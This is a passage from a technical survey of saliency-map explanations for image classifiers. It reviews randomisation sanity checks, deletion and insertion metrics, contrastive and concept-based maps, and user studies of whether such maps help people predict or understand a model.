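| Pixel value | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Gradient | 1 | −1 | 2 | 1 |

The gradient is 1 in the flat parts of the row and differs at the edge. Adebayo and colleagues derive the same effect for a two-dimensional network with one 3 by 3 filter. The gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the surrounding units are active, and that pattern changes at edges in the image. They suggest something similar may happen in deeper networks but don't prove it.

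*A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (Nie, Zhang and Patel, 2018) showed that Guided Backpropagation partly reconstructs the input image. Take a patch of two pixels with the values 1 and 0, and the four filters (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). Each filter occurs twice, once with a weight of +1 towards the class logit and once with −1. Only (1, 1) and (1, −1) respond to the patch, since the other two give a negative result. The ordinary gradient adds both copies of each responding filter with opposite signs, so the total is (0, 0). Guided Backpropagation drops the copies with negative weight, and the rest add up to (2, 0), which is the patch at twice its brightness. For a second class with the signs of all the weights reversed, Guided Backpropagation again gives (2, 0).

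Nie and colleagues proved that this happens approximately in any network with one convolutional layer, random weights and enough filters. Fewer filters are needed when each filter is small. For 3 by 3 filters on a colour image, they estimate that an error below 0.1 takes on the order of a thousand. The ordinary gradient of the same network is noise. They extend the argument to deeper random networks, but it doesn't carry over directly to trained ones, whose weights are no longer random, so the evidence for those is experimental. In a trained VGG-16 with a photograph of a tabby cat, the Guided Backpropagation map stayed almost the same whichever class they chose, while the gradient map changed considerably. A map that is the same for "tabby" and for an unrelated class can't explain why the network chose "tabby".

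### Objections to the tests

Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argue in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that the choice of images could account for the failures. An MNIST image contains only a digit on an empty background. A network with random weights may still respond more to the digit than to the background, so a map that shows the digit could be correct for both the random network and the trained one. The two maps would then match even if the method were perfectly faithful. Many ImageNet photographs also show a single object in the middle. The task confounds the effect of the network on the map because it determines both what the trained network learns and which images the researchers use for the comparison.

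Yona and Greenfeld therefore designed tasks in which a trained and an untrained network should highlight different places:

- In one, the network had to tell whole digits from digits whose bottom half was missing.
- In another, some digits came with a rectangle or an empty circle beside them. One network learned to name the addition and another to name the digit, both with 99 percent accuracy.
- In the third, each image combined two small photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. A ResNet-18 reached about 77 percent accuracy.

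Guided Backpropagation passed. When the picture contained an added shape, its maps highlighted the shape for one network and the digit for the other. In the combined photographs, the maps highlighted the espresso for the trained network and both halves for the random one.

The evidence consists of example maps, but it is enough to refute the claim that Guided Backpropagation ignores the model entirely. It doesn't contradict the theorem by Nie and colleagues, which concerns random weights. It also gives little reassurance to someone with an ordinary photograph, because if a trained and a ruined network produce similar maps for the junco, the map can't show whether the network learned anything about juncos, whatever the cause of the similarity. Yona and Greenfeld conclude instead that the test may be too weak to separate the methods, since both gradients and Guided Backpropagation pass it on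 suitable tasks.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object to using the amount of change as a grade. They show that noise gets the best grades. SSIM contains the factor

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C}$$

where $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are the variances of the two maps in a patch, $\sigma_{AB}$ is their covariance and $C$ is a small constant. Suppose both variances are 1 and $C$ is 0.01. Two maps with a covariance of 0.5 get a value of about 0.5. Two unrelated noise patterns have a covariance of 0 and get 0.005, which counts as an almost perfect response to randomisation. Gradients of deep networks resemble noise, so part of their good result may have nothing to do with faithfulness.

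Binder and colleagues also object that randomising from the top leaves much of the network as it was. If the lower layers don't respond to the smooth surface of a lake, no random layer above them can make the lake matter, and a faithful map should leave it dark before and after randomisation. Strong signals also tend to stay influential. Suppose one group of units is at least five times as active as another group of the same size. By their theorem, random weights have at most about a 6 percent chance of making the weaker group contribute more to a positive total. In networks such as ResNet, skip connections carry signals around a layer unchanged. After Binder and colleagues randomised one layer near the top of a ResNet-34, the 1,000 logits still correlated clearly with their old values, so a faithful map should have changed only a little.

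This is a good reason not to expect completely different maps after partial randomisation. But the image reconstruction better explains why Guided Backpropagation's maps hardly changed when the lower layers were random too.

Binder and colleagues also found that Guided Backpropagation did better than gradients, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients in an occlusion test. On 1,000 ImageNet photographs, they replaced the 30 highest-scoring patches of each image with blurred copies and recorded how far the output fell. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which distributes the output backwards through the layers, also did well. Several members of the team had helped to develop LRP, so they have an interest in the dispute. The use of blurring may also have affected the results. Blurring a patch removes its edges, so a map that marks edges could give high scores to the patches where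 blurring lowers the output most, even if the map depends little on the network.

The two sides agree on more than the titles suggest. Binder and colleagues accept that changing the weights should change the map, and recommend a yes-or-no test instead of a ranking. They also cite a reply by Sundararajan and Taly, two of the inventors of Integrated Gradients, who found that their method passes when the attributions keep their signs. Binder and colleagues also suggest revising the test to ignore pixels to which the lower layers don't respond and to leave out whatever passes through skip connections. They concede that such corrections depend on the architecture, so the test would no longer apply to every network in the same way.

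### Deletion, insertion and retraining

Automated scores are meant to measure a map's faithfulness to a network without altering the network. A deletion score measures how quickly the output falls as pixels or regions are removed, starting with those that have the highest attribution scores. An insertion score measures how quickly the output rises as they are added in the same order to an empty or blurred image. If the map is faithful, the output should change quickly in both tests.

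The table uses the photograph of the dog's head, the name tag and the sky from the section on SHAP. It compares a map that ranks the head first with one that ranks the sky first.

| Regions, highest score first | Dog probability as regions disappear | Dog probability as regions appear |
|---|---|---|
| Head, tag, sky | 0.9, 0.4, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.5, 0.9, 0.9 |
| Sky, tag, head | 0.9, 0.9, 0.5, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.1, 0.4, 0.9 |

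To get a single number, one can average the drops from the original output. For one image and $L$ removals, this is

$$\frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{k=1}^{L}\bigl[f(x^{(0)}) - f(x^{(k)})\bigr]$$

where $x^{(k)}$ is the image after $k$ removals. The map that ranks the head first gets (0.5 + 0.8 + 0.8)/4, or 0.525, and the other gets 0.3. One can also remove the lowest-scoring regions first, in which case a good map should produce small drops. With the same filling, this produces the same images as insertion, in reverse order.

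These scores can disagree because they measure different properties of a map. Suppose a picture shows two dogs and some grass, and either dog alone is enough for a dog probability of 0.9. One map ranks both dogs above the grass, and another ranks one dog first, the grass second and the other dog last. Both maps get the highest possible insertion score, since the first dog raises the probability to 0.9. The map that ranks both dogs above the grass gets the better deletion score, because the probability falls only when both dogs are gone. A third kind of score removes one pixel at a time and correlates each drop in probability with the pixel's attribution score. If it removed whole regions instead, it would show no drop for either dog, as occlusion does, because the other dog would remain.

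Tomsett and colleagues compared such scores on 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, using a network with 86 percent accuracy. They tested gradient maps, gradient times input, a version of SHAP for neural networks, and deep Taylor decomposition, which is related to LRP, with an edge detector as a control. They filled the removed pixels with either the dataset's average colour or random colours.

When the highest-scoring pixels were removed first, gradient times input did best if average colours replaced them, and SHAP did best if random colours did. When the lowest-scoring pixels were removed first, the ranking was roughly reversed. The edge detector and deep Taylor decomposition did best, and gradient times input did worst. The edge detector therefore scored well on a measure of faithfulness to the network, even though it doesn't use the network.

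Tomsett and colleagues offer two explanations. Edge detectors give low scores to large areas of even colour, and replacing those areas with the average colour removes little that the network needs. SHAP and gradient times input also produce negative scores, so removing the lowest-scoring pixels first removes evidence against the class. The network already gave the class a probability above 99 percent on most images, so the output had almost no room to rise. On images where the probability was lower, both methods did better than removing pixels in a random order.

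The scores were also inconsistent from one image to the next. The highest agreement was 0.48, on a scale where 1 means that every image ranks the methods in the same order and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Researchers often treat anything below 0.65 as unreliable. The study covers one small network, and Tomsett and colleagues present it as proof that such scores can be unreliable, not that they always are. But anyone who advertises a method with a single deletion score should at least say what replaced the deleted pixels. Choosing the replacement raises the same problems as choosing SHAP's baseline, and a method that uses the same replacement as the test may have an advantage.

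A network may fail on images with missing pixels just because it was never trained on such images. Remove-and-retrain (ROAR) addresses this by computing a map for every training image, removing the highest-scoring pixels and training a new network on the altered images. If the maps identified the important pixels, the new network should be much less accurate. ROAR requires a new round of training for each proportion of pixels removed, and it evaluates a method as a whole, so it can't show whether one particular map is faithful.

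Retraining also measures how much the removed pixels matter to a new network, which may learn something different from the original. In the watermark example, a faithful map highlights the watermarks, so all the watermarks are removed. The new network then learns to recognise horses instead, its accuracy hardly falls, and the faithful map scores badly. The gaps can also reveal the class if they have the shape of the object.

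Chaszczewicz adds that even a perfect score would not show that a method is useful, because users draw their own conclusions from the pictures it produces. Datasets with a known correct map avoid some of these problems, but a method that does well on them may not do well on real photographs.

### Explanations found in random networks

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Standard software found brain activity related to the photographs, because the analysis didn't correct for the many places it tested. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, a position paper from December 2025, argues that research on neural networks has the same problem. Its own demonstration uses a language model with random weights, from which standard methods seemed to recover whether film reviews were positive or negative. Its evidence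 on saliency maps comes from the experiments by Adebayo and colleagues.

The paper recommends using random networks as a control group. Suppose someone claims that a bird classifier relies on the bird in the image, because 70 percent of the total score in its map falls inside the bird's outline. They could compute the same percentage for 20 copies of the network with random weights. If all 20 stay below 70 percent, the p-value is 1/21, or just under 0.05. If one reaches 70 percent, the p-value rises to 2/21, or about 0.10, and the original result is weak evidence that training affected the percentage.

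The dispute over randomisation then becomes a question of which network to compare against. One of Binder and colleagues' complaints is that a fully random network is a poor stand-in for a slightly faulty one, and it is. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists alternatives for testing narrower questions, such as networks with only one random block, networks trained on shuffled labels, and copies saved partway through training. A user who suspects that a network hasn't finished learning would get more from a comparison with the saved copies than with a random network.

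Beating a random network is still a weak test, as the paper acknowledges. A deeper problem, it argues, is that several incompatible explanations can fit the same observations equally well. Better statistics can't resolve this, so the paper recommends reporting every explanation that fits, along with its uncertainty. For saliency maps, it cites work in which small changes to an image altered the map but not the prediction.

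### Similar predictions, different maps

In *Non-Identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (April 2026), Re Depaolini and Hasson tested whether networks that predict equally well also produce similar maps. Their networks predicted how authentic people find AI-generated images, using 1,367 images and ratings from 25 people. The researchers took six pretrained image networks, kept their weights fixed, and trained a small network on top of each to predict the average rating. They repeated the training ten times per architecture, with different random starting weights and different divisions of the images.

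Within an architecture, the Grad-CAM maps were very similar, with average correlations of 0.78 to 0.99, compared with 0.76 to 0.88 for LIME. The Grad-CAM similarity is partly expected, because the convolutional layer it uses was identical in all ten versions. Training whole networks from scratch could produce much more variation. Repeatability is also weak evidence of faithfulness, since an edge detector, which ignores the model, would give exactly the same map every time.

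Agreement between architectures was much weaker, with Grad-CAM maps correlating moderately at best. When the researchers masked patches of three sizes around every pixel and recorded the change in the predicted rating, the correlations between architectures were close to zero on average. The only exception was VGG-16 and VGG-19, at 0.35. Some of the low correlation may be noise, because masking produces much finer maps than Grad-CAM, and fine maps need to match more closely to correlate.

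When two networks' maps disagree, both maps may still be faithful, because one network may use the horse and the other the watermark. But the disagreement undermines using a network's map to infer which cues people use, since Re Depaolini and Hasson would have reached different conclusions about people depending on which network they had picked.

The predictions of the two VGG networks correlated with the authenticity ratings at 0.54 and 0.56, in the same range as those of the other four architectures. But people tend to rate an image as more authentic if they also rate its quality highly. Controlling for quality reduced the correlations to 0.01 and 0.03 for the VGG networks, and to between 0.15 and 0.24 for the other four. The VGG networks' Grad-CAM maps were almost perfectly repeatable, at 0.99, but a viewer who used them to learn what makes an image look real would mostly have seen what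 makes it look well made.

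## Why knowing where does not tell what

Even a faithful saliency map that highlights a husky's face doesn't show which property of the face the classifier uses. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that such a map leaves out too much to count as an explanation.

### The husky and the flute

Her argument has three premises and a conclusion:

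1. A saliency map can show which parts of an image the classifier uses and which it ignores.
2. It doesn't show what the classifier does with the parts it uses.
3. The maps for several classes can be essentially the same.
4. So the map for the predicted class may not explain why the classifier chose that class.

Rudin presents two saliency maps for the same photograph of a husky, one showing the evidence for "Siberian husky" and the other the evidence for "transverse flute". The maps look essentially the same, so the highlighted area doesn't explain why the photograph should be labelled a husky rather than a flute.

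Rudin presents this as a separate problem from unfaithful maps, but she expects maps for different classes to look similar partly because many methods highlight edges, which is a failure of faithfulness. Faithful maps can look alike too. Suppose the face adds 10 to the husky logit and the background adds 1, while the face adds 2 to the flute logit and the background adds 0.2. After rescaling to a maximum of 1, both maps give the face 1 and the background 0.1. The maps are identical, but if both logits start at zero and there are no other classes, the husky probability is over 99.9 percent.

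Maps for different classes can look similar even when both classes are in the picture. *Saliency Methods for Explaining Adversarial Attacks* (2019) compared Guided Backpropagation maps for different objects in the same photograph. When every pixel was reduced to one of two values, the maps for different classes matched almost everywhere. In the flute example, the similarity may come from rescaling, because the model gives the flute a very low score. Printing the logits next to the maps would show this low score.

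The third premise doesn't hold for every method. *There and Back Again* (2020) compared maps for the classes that VGG-16 ranked most and least likely. For Grad-CAM and two gradient-based methods, the two maps were negatively correlated, so areas that scored high in one tended to score low in the other. The second premise doesn't depend on the third. Even if the flute map were blank, the husky map would show only that the face matters.

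Rudin also criticises researchers for showing only the map for the correct class. If a method gives every class the same map, that map looks just as convincing when the classifier is always wrong. Showing the map for a second class would reveal that the maps are the same.

### Contrastive maps

A contrastive map shows which areas favour one class over its rivals. Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025), in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, tested a version that subtracts a weighted average of the other classes' maps:

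$$\phi_i^t - \sum_{s \neq t} \alpha_s\,\phi_i^s, \qquad \alpha_s = \frac{\exp S_s}{\sum_{k \neq t} \exp S_k}$$

Here $\phi_i^t$ is the ordinary score of pixel $i$ for class $t$, and $S_s$ is the logit of class $s$. An implausible class such as the flute gets almost no weight. For gradient maps, the result is the gradient of the probability up to a constant factor, because the formula from the section on gradient maps can be rewritten as

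$$\frac{\partial P_t}{\partial x} = P_t(1-P_t)\left(\frac{\partial S_t}{\partial x} - \sum_{s \neq t}\alpha_s\frac{\partial S_s}{\partial x}\right)$$

Suppose the only plausible classes for a photograph are the husky and the malamute, a similar sled dog. The maps below use made-up scores.

| Map | Face | Snow |
|---|---|---|
| Husky, ordinary | 6 | 1 |
| Malamute, ordinary | 5 | 2 |
| Husky, contrastive | 1 | −1 |
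| Malamute, contrastive | −1 | 1 |

The ordinary maps both highlight the face. The contrastive maps show that the face favours the husky and the snow favours the malamute.

Eriksson and colleagues found the same pattern in bird photographs where the second most likely class had a probability above 0.1. The ordinary maps for the top two classes were very similar, while the contrastive maps were almost complementary. This is partly because of the formula, which makes each contrastive map the other with its signs reversed when only two classes are plausible.

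Their blurring test is better evidence. They blurred everything except the areas that a map marked as favouring the second most likely class. That class's share of the top two classes' combined probability rose from 29 percent to 46 percent with ordinary Grad-CAM and to 76 percent with the contrastive version, so the contrastive maps were better at finding areas that affect the choice between the two classes.

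Contrastive maps are most useful when the evidence for each class is in a different place. *Explaining Convolutional Neural Networks using Softmax Gradient Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (2019) found that, in pictures containing a zebra and other objects, ordinary LRP highlighted the other objects as well as the zebra, while contrastive versions isolated the zebra. Contrastive maps would be less useful for telling a husky from a malamute, because the evidence for both breeds would be in the same part of the picture, the dog's face.

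*CASE* (2025) removes evidence that a class shares with the classes the model most often confuses it with. Suppose one feature map responds to thick fur and another to a grey-and-white pattern, both on the face. The husky logit has gradients of 3 and 1 for these feature maps, and the confused classes have average gradients of 2 and 0. CASE subtracts the part of the husky gradient that points in the same direction as the average, which leaves 0 and 1, so only the pattern still counts. But the final map, like Grad-CAM's, has only one score per position, so it highlights the face without showing that the pattern was the reason.

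### Five readings of one highlighted face

A highlighted husky face fits at least five explanations of what the classifier uses. Under each explanation, a different change to the photograph would lower the husky logit.

| Property the classifier may use | Altered image that tests it |
|---|---|
| Fur texture | Smooth away the individual hairs, but keep the colours and the outline |
| Colour | Tint the fur green without changing its brightness |
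| Outline | Round off the pointed ears, but leave the rest of the face alone |
| Eye shape | Replace the almond-shaped eyes with round ones of the same colour |
| Contrast with the snow | Match the snow next to the face to the brightness of the adjoining fur |

If only the green dog gets a lower husky logit, the classifier probably uses colour. But the tests can interfere with each other. Rounding off the ears also changes where the fur meets the snow. If either texture or outline is enough on its own, as in the OR model, only altering both will have much effect. Testing every combination of the five alterations takes 32 images, including the original.

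An alteration can also change the output for reasons unrelated to the property. Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022) measured this in *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*, using artificial images of two block animals, Peeky and Stretchy, which differ in the position of their legs. In the training images, colour and block shape were also related to the class, while background, rotation and bending were not. The researchers changed one property at a time and recorded the classifier's response. In the table, $R^2$ is the share of the variation in the logit changes that a straight-line relationship with the property explains.

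| Property changed | Predictions that flipped | Median logit change | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leg position | 41.7% | 2.49 | 0.93 |
| Animal colour | 7.1% | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| Block shape | 3.9% | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| Rotation | 3.5% | 0.67 | 0.00 |
| Bending | 3.6% | 0.61 | 0.00 |
| Background | 2.6% | 0.52 | 0.01 |

Rotating the animal changed the logit more than reshaping its blocks did, but not in a consistent direction. A lower logit for one altered husky is therefore weak evidence. A better test would alter many husky photographs and compare the effect with that of alterations that shouldn't matter.

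Colour and block shape also occupy the same pixels in these images, so a saliency map couldn't separate them.

### How viewers fill the gap

A viewer who knows only which area is highlighted has to use other knowledge to guess which property of it mattered. *See What I Mean?* (Labarta, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) presents a model called CUE, which describes how people understand explanations in three steps. In perception, the viewer notices a red area. In comprehension, they work out that red means a high score. In interpretation, they connect the area to the classifier's decision, using what they know about the subject, the model and the method. Someone who recognises huskies by their eyes might then conclude that the classifier does too. Better colours can help with perception and comprehension, but they can't show which property mattered, because the map doesn't contain that information.

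Labarta and colleagues showed 455 people heatmaps in three colour scales and asked them whether the classifier's prediction was correct. Participants' average accuracy was 51.4 percent, close to chance, but their average confidence was 73 percent. The paper reports no significant differences in accuracy between the colour scales, but its published tests compare participants with and without visual impairments on each scale rather than comparing the scales directly.

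The 78 participants with visual impairments, most of them colour-blind, were less confident of what they saw than the other participants. The gap was larger with Cividis, a colour scale designed for people with colour vision deficiencies, than with an ordinary blue-white-red scale (0.46 versus 0.30, where 0 means no difference between the groups and 1 means complete separation).

The form of the display also affects which maps people accept as good. Zhao, Li and Berger (2023), in *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations*, showed 90 people Grad-CAM maps as heatmaps, contour lines or binary masks, which divide the image into highlighted and unhighlighted areas. Each person saw nine versions of a map with different display settings and selected those that captured the object well. They selected an average of 3.6 versions when the map covered the object and spilled over its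 edges, but 2.4 when it covered only part of the object.

As overlap with the object improved, approval rose faster for heatmaps and contours than for masks. Zhao and colleagues suggest that people used the gradations to discount weakly highlighted areas. Viewers were judging how well the map matched the object, not how the model reasoned, but their preference for generous coverage is unhelpful to anyone who wants to know what the model uses. A map highlighting only the eyes would rule out more of the five readings than one highlighting the whole dog, but these viewers would probably have liked it less.

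Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022), in *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*, propose that people expect a classifier to decide as they would, and then compare its map with the one they would have drawn themselves. In their formula, the probability that a viewer assigns to class $c$ after seeing map $e$ of image $x$ is

$$P(c \mid e, x) \propto P(c \mid x)\,\exp\bigl[-\lambda\,(1 - \mathrm{sim}(e, e_c))\bigr]$$

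$P(c \mid x)$ is what the viewer expects without a map, $e_c$ is the map they would draw for the class, sim measures how similar the two maps are, and $\lambda$ determines how much that similarity matters.

Suppose a picture shows a husky pulling a sled, and a viewer thinks there is a 70 percent chance that the classifier chose "husky" and a 30 percent chance that it chose "sled". The map highlights the dog's face. Its similarity to the map the viewer would draw is 0.8 for "husky" and 0.2 for "sled". With $\lambda = 2$, the probability of "husky" rises to about 89 percent. If the alternative is "malamute" instead of "sled", the viewer would highlight the dog's face for both classes, so the similarities are equal and the probability stays at 70 percent. According to this theory, a map can't help viewers choose between classes they would recognise by the same area.

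Yang and colleagues tested the theory on 89 photographs. Without maps, participants expected the classifier to pick the correct label 73 percent of the time, but it had done so for only 30 of the 89. Across the photographs, the theory's predictions correlated at 0.86 with the answers of participants who saw maps, and they matched those answers better than the expectations of participants who saw no map. Participants said which class they thought the classifier had chosen, so the study doesn't show which property they thought it had used.

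Viewers are confused partly because they don't know which question a map is meant to answer. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (Elisha, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) classifies maps by whether they compare the prediction with an alternative and whether they concern a single class or a group.

| | Single class | Group of classes |
|---|---|---|
| No alternative | Why husky? | Why dog? |
| With an alternative | Why husky and not Shih Tzu? | Why dog and not cat? |

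Labelling each map with the question it answers would prevent some misreadings, since evidence that separates huskies from Shih Tzus may be irrelevant to separating dogs from cats. But labels wouldn't solve the problem of the five readings. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* itself gives the example of a map "highlighting fur texture". A map can only highlight the area where the fur is, and the viewer supplies the idea that texture matters.

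### Naming the concepts

An obvious remedy is to add the missing property by name. TCAV, short for Testing with Concept Activation Vectors, does this for concepts that the user chooses, such as stripes. The user collects example images of the concept, and TCAV finds a direction $v$ in the activations of one layer that separates them from other images. The rate at which the logit changes in this direction is

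$$\nabla S_c \cdot v$$

where the gradient is taken with respect to the layer's activations. TCAV reports how often this rate is positive among images of the class. If it is positive for 80 of 100 zebra photographs, the score for stripes is 0.8.

This gives the user information that a map can't, but it doesn't show where the concept appears in the image, and it measures sensitivity rather than contribution. The direction may also capture whatever else the examples have in common. If every example of blue eyes is a dog in the snow, the score for "blue eyes" may partly measure the effect of snow.

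Concept Relevance Propagation, from *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022), produces separate maps for individual units or concepts inside the network. It extends LRP by following only the relevance that passes through the chosen unit. One unit in VGG-16 seemed to stand for "animal on branch". In a picture of a bee-eater, a kind of bird, tracing that unit's relevance back to lower layers led to units for feathers, threads or fur together with horizontal structures.

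This is much more specific than a highlighted bird. But people name such units by looking at images that activate them, so it can still be unclear what a unit detects. If all the example images for a unit show husky faces, the unit may respond to the fur, the outline or the eyes.

*CRAFT* (2022) finds concepts automatically by breaking the activations down into a small number of recurring patterns. In matrix form,

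$$A \approx UW$$

where each row of $A$ contains the activations for one image patch, each row of $W$ is a concept, and $U$ records how strongly each concept is present in each patch. CRAFT then estimates how important each concept is for the class and draws a map for each. This separates patterns that an ordinary map would merge, but the viewer still has to work out what each pattern means.

*ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026) automates the naming as well. A language model generates visual attributes for each class, such as "blue eyes" for a husky, and a segmentation model searches the images for them. ConEx computes a concept direction from these segments and uses it to draw a map. To weight the concept, it sets the highlighted area to zero and measures the relative drop in the class probability. If the probability falls from 0.9 to 0.6, the weight is one third.

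A concept's name can be more specific than the evidence for it. Setting the eyes to zero removes their colour, shape and texture together, so a drop doesn't show that blue matters. The concept direction doesn't show this either, because ConEx contrasts segments of blue eyes with segments of other concepts, which need not include brown eyes. Changing the eyes from blue to brown in the same photograph would test this more directly.

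In one study, 58 participants saw an image with one concept highlighted and had to pick the matching concept from five candidates. They were right 72 percent of the time with ConEx, compared with 58 and 34 percent for two earlier methods. This shows that people could recognise the concepts, but not that they understood how the classifier used them.

Sixt and colleagues did test whether concepts help people understand a classifier. They recruited 240 people for their study of Peeky and Stretchy and analysed the answers of 192. Each participant saw one of three displays:

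- a plain grid of 50 images, sorted by the classifier's output
- automatically discovered concepts, each illustrated by example images with the relevant regions highlighted
- counterfactual images, which changed gradually to make the classifier favour one class or the other

Participants then decided whether each of five properties was relevant to the classifier. With concepts, 32.2 percent of answers were correct, compared with 80.8 percent for the plain grid. Guessing would give 50 percent, so the concepts misled people. For instance, about 81 percent of those who saw concepts thought the background was relevant, although it wasn't. One participant noticed that the animal was highlighted and wrote that "it could be because of color, shape or rotation".

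The study shows that adding concepts to highlighted regions can leave people worse off than simply comparing images and predictions, but it doesn't refute concept-based explanations in general. Sixt and colleagues designed the images so that relevant properties overlapped. They tested unnamed concepts from a method related to CRAFT, but didn't test CRAFT itself, TCAV or Concept Relevance Propagation. The five concepts they showed had correlations of only 0.21 to 0.34 with the classifier's output, so clearer concepts might have worked better.

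Counterfactual images did about as well as the plain grid overall, with 84.5 percent correct answers. They were better at revealing the two most important properties. Everyone who saw them recognised that leg position mattered, compared with 86 percent for the grid, and 82 percent recognised that colour mattered, compared with 59 percent. But they were worse for the background, with 79 percent accuracy compared with 96 percent for the grid. The counterfactuals slightly altered the background colour, and 12 people took this to mean that the classifier used it.

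## What people can do with a saliency map

Sixt and colleagues asked people which properties of an image a classifier used. Most other experiments on saliency maps measure whether people like a map, whether it helps them predict what the classifier will do, or whether it helps them make better decisions. A map can achieve one of these without the others. For example, a doctor might find the heatmap on an X-ray convincing and accept a wrong diagnosis because of it.

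### A review of 68 user studies

*How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024) reviews 68 user studies from 52 publications. It covers only how people performed a task, measured for example by their accuracy, speed or how often they agreed with the classifier. It excludes ratings of trust and satisfaction.

Of the 68 studies, 47 compared people who saw maps with people who did the same task without them. Benefits appeared in 26 of these studies (55.3 percent), null effects in 33 (70.2 percent) and harms in 14 (29.8 percent). These numbers add up to more than 47 because one study can report several results, such as a benefit overall but harm in one condition. The counts don't measure the size of the effects. The studies also vary in quality because Müller did not exclude any for weak methods, and only 52.9 percent of the 68 reported a statistical analysis. Still, if maps reliably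 improved performance, null effects should not be more common than benefits.

Müller distinguishes between AI-focused tasks, which ask about the classifier, and image-focused tasks, which ask about the picture.

| | AI-focused tasks | Image-focused tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Typical question | Which label will the classifier give this photograph? | Which species is this bird? |
| Share of the 68 studies | 54.4% | 39.7% |
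| Benefits occurred mostly when the classifier was | wrong | right |

The remaining 5.9 percent of studies covered both kinds of task. Benefits were more common in AI-focused tasks, particularly when people had to find out whether a classifier relied on something it shouldn't.

One explanation for the last row of the table is that people expect a classifier to correctly classify images that they find easy themselves. A map that highlights an odd area can correct this expectation, which helps them predict the classifier's mistakes. In an image-focused task, the map has to highlight the feature that identifies the bird, which is more likely when the classifier has identified the bird correctly.

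The pattern has exceptions, and the two kinds of task can be hard to tell apart. Müller calls it an image-focused task to decide whether part of an image matches a given word, and an AI-focused task to decide whether to accept a classifier's label, but acknowledges that the two tasks have the same structure.

### Satisfaction and ability

Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, measured both what people thought of the maps and what they could do with them. They analysed answers from 166 graduates in information and communication technology, each of whom saw maps from only one method (Grad-CAM, Guided Backpropagation or LIME). The classifier was a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. For each of 12 classes, participants studied three photographs with their maps, estimated what percentage of images in the class the network would classify correctly, and predicted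 which of six other photographs it would get right. At the end, they rated their satisfaction and trust on a scale from 1 to 5.

| | Grad-CAM | Guided Backpropagation | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with the maps | 3.98 | 3.91 | 3.87 |
| Trust in the maps | 3.35 | 3.34 | 3.41 |
| Trust in the classifier | 3.22 | 3.19 | 3.27 |
| Average error in estimating class accuracy, in percentage points | 18.1 | 20.3 | 21.3 |
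| Wrong predictions for single photographs | 37% | 39% | 40% |

Satisfaction ratings did not differ significantly between the methods, but Grad-CAM users estimated the classifier's accuracy on a class significantly better than the other two groups, by 2.2 and 3.2 points. They also made better predictions about single photographs than LIME users, but not significantly better than Guided Backpropagation users.

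Grad-CAM's advantage may be partly due to how the maps were displayed. Its colours were laid over a clearly visible photograph, while the photograph was faint behind the LIME maps and missing from the Guided Backpropagation maps. Everyone could see the original image directly above the map, but Grad-CAM users didn't have to match the two in their heads.

All three groups were satisfied with the maps, but they misjudged whether the network was right on more than a third of the photographs. Someone who marked every photograph as correctly classified would make only as many errors as the network itself, so an error rate of 37 percent is good only if the network failed on more than 37 percent of the photographs. This is a stricter comparison than tossing a coin, which would give an error rate of 50 percent. The study also had no group without maps, so it can't show whether any of the three methods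 helped.

### Predicting the model

In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020) asked 64 people with a technical background to predict whether a VGG-16 network would report a cat in seven test photographs and a horse in another seven. For each test photograph, participants could study 12 similar examples along with the network's results. The network had found the animal in six of the examples, missed it in three, and reported an animal that wasn't there in the other three. Half of the participants also saw LRP maps of the examples, while the other half saw no maps. Nobody saw a map of the test photograph, so participants had to apply what they had learned from the examples.

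Participants with maps predicted 60.7 percent of the results correctly, compared with 55.1 percent for those without, or about 8.5 instead of 7.7 photographs out of 14. The difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.045). Seeing the network's numerical scores made no significant difference.

Even with the maps, participants predicted the network's output no better than someone who always answered that it would report the animal. The network did so in ten of the 14 test photographs (six correct detections and four false alarms) and missed the animal in the other four, so this constant answer would have been right 71 percent of the time. Participants didn't know these proportions.

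Participants were especially bad at predicting the network's errors. Averaged over all groups, they correctly predicted 79.4 percent of the correct detections, 46.9 percent of the false alarms and 36.7 percent of the misses. They expected the network to be correct in 67.3 percent of cases, but it was correct in only 42.9 percent. Alqaraawi and colleagues note that maps help little with misses, because they usually highlight very little when the network has found hardly any evidence for the animal. From such a map, a viewer can tell that something is missing but not what it is.

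The maps changed what people noticed. Participants listed the features they thought the network was sensitive to. With maps, 83.9 percent of these were features a map can highlight, such as legs, a tail or an outline, compared with 54.6 percent without maps. People who saw no maps mentioned the background and colour more often. This focus on highlighted features is useful if the network relies on legs and tails, but if it fails because a photograph is too dark, the maps may have drawn attention away from the cause, since darkness affects the whole image.

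#### Husky, leaf and fox

Whether maps help people predict a model depends heavily on the classes, as Colin, Fel and colleagues (2022) found in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*. They ran the same experiment in three settings, with about 240 people in each:

- In the husky and wolf setting, the classifier relied on the background instead of the animal.
- In the leaf setting, it distinguished two plant families whose leaves people can't tell apart by shape.
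- In the fox setting, it had to distinguish kit foxes from red foxes, which it often confused. Half of the photographs in the experiment were ones it had misclassified.

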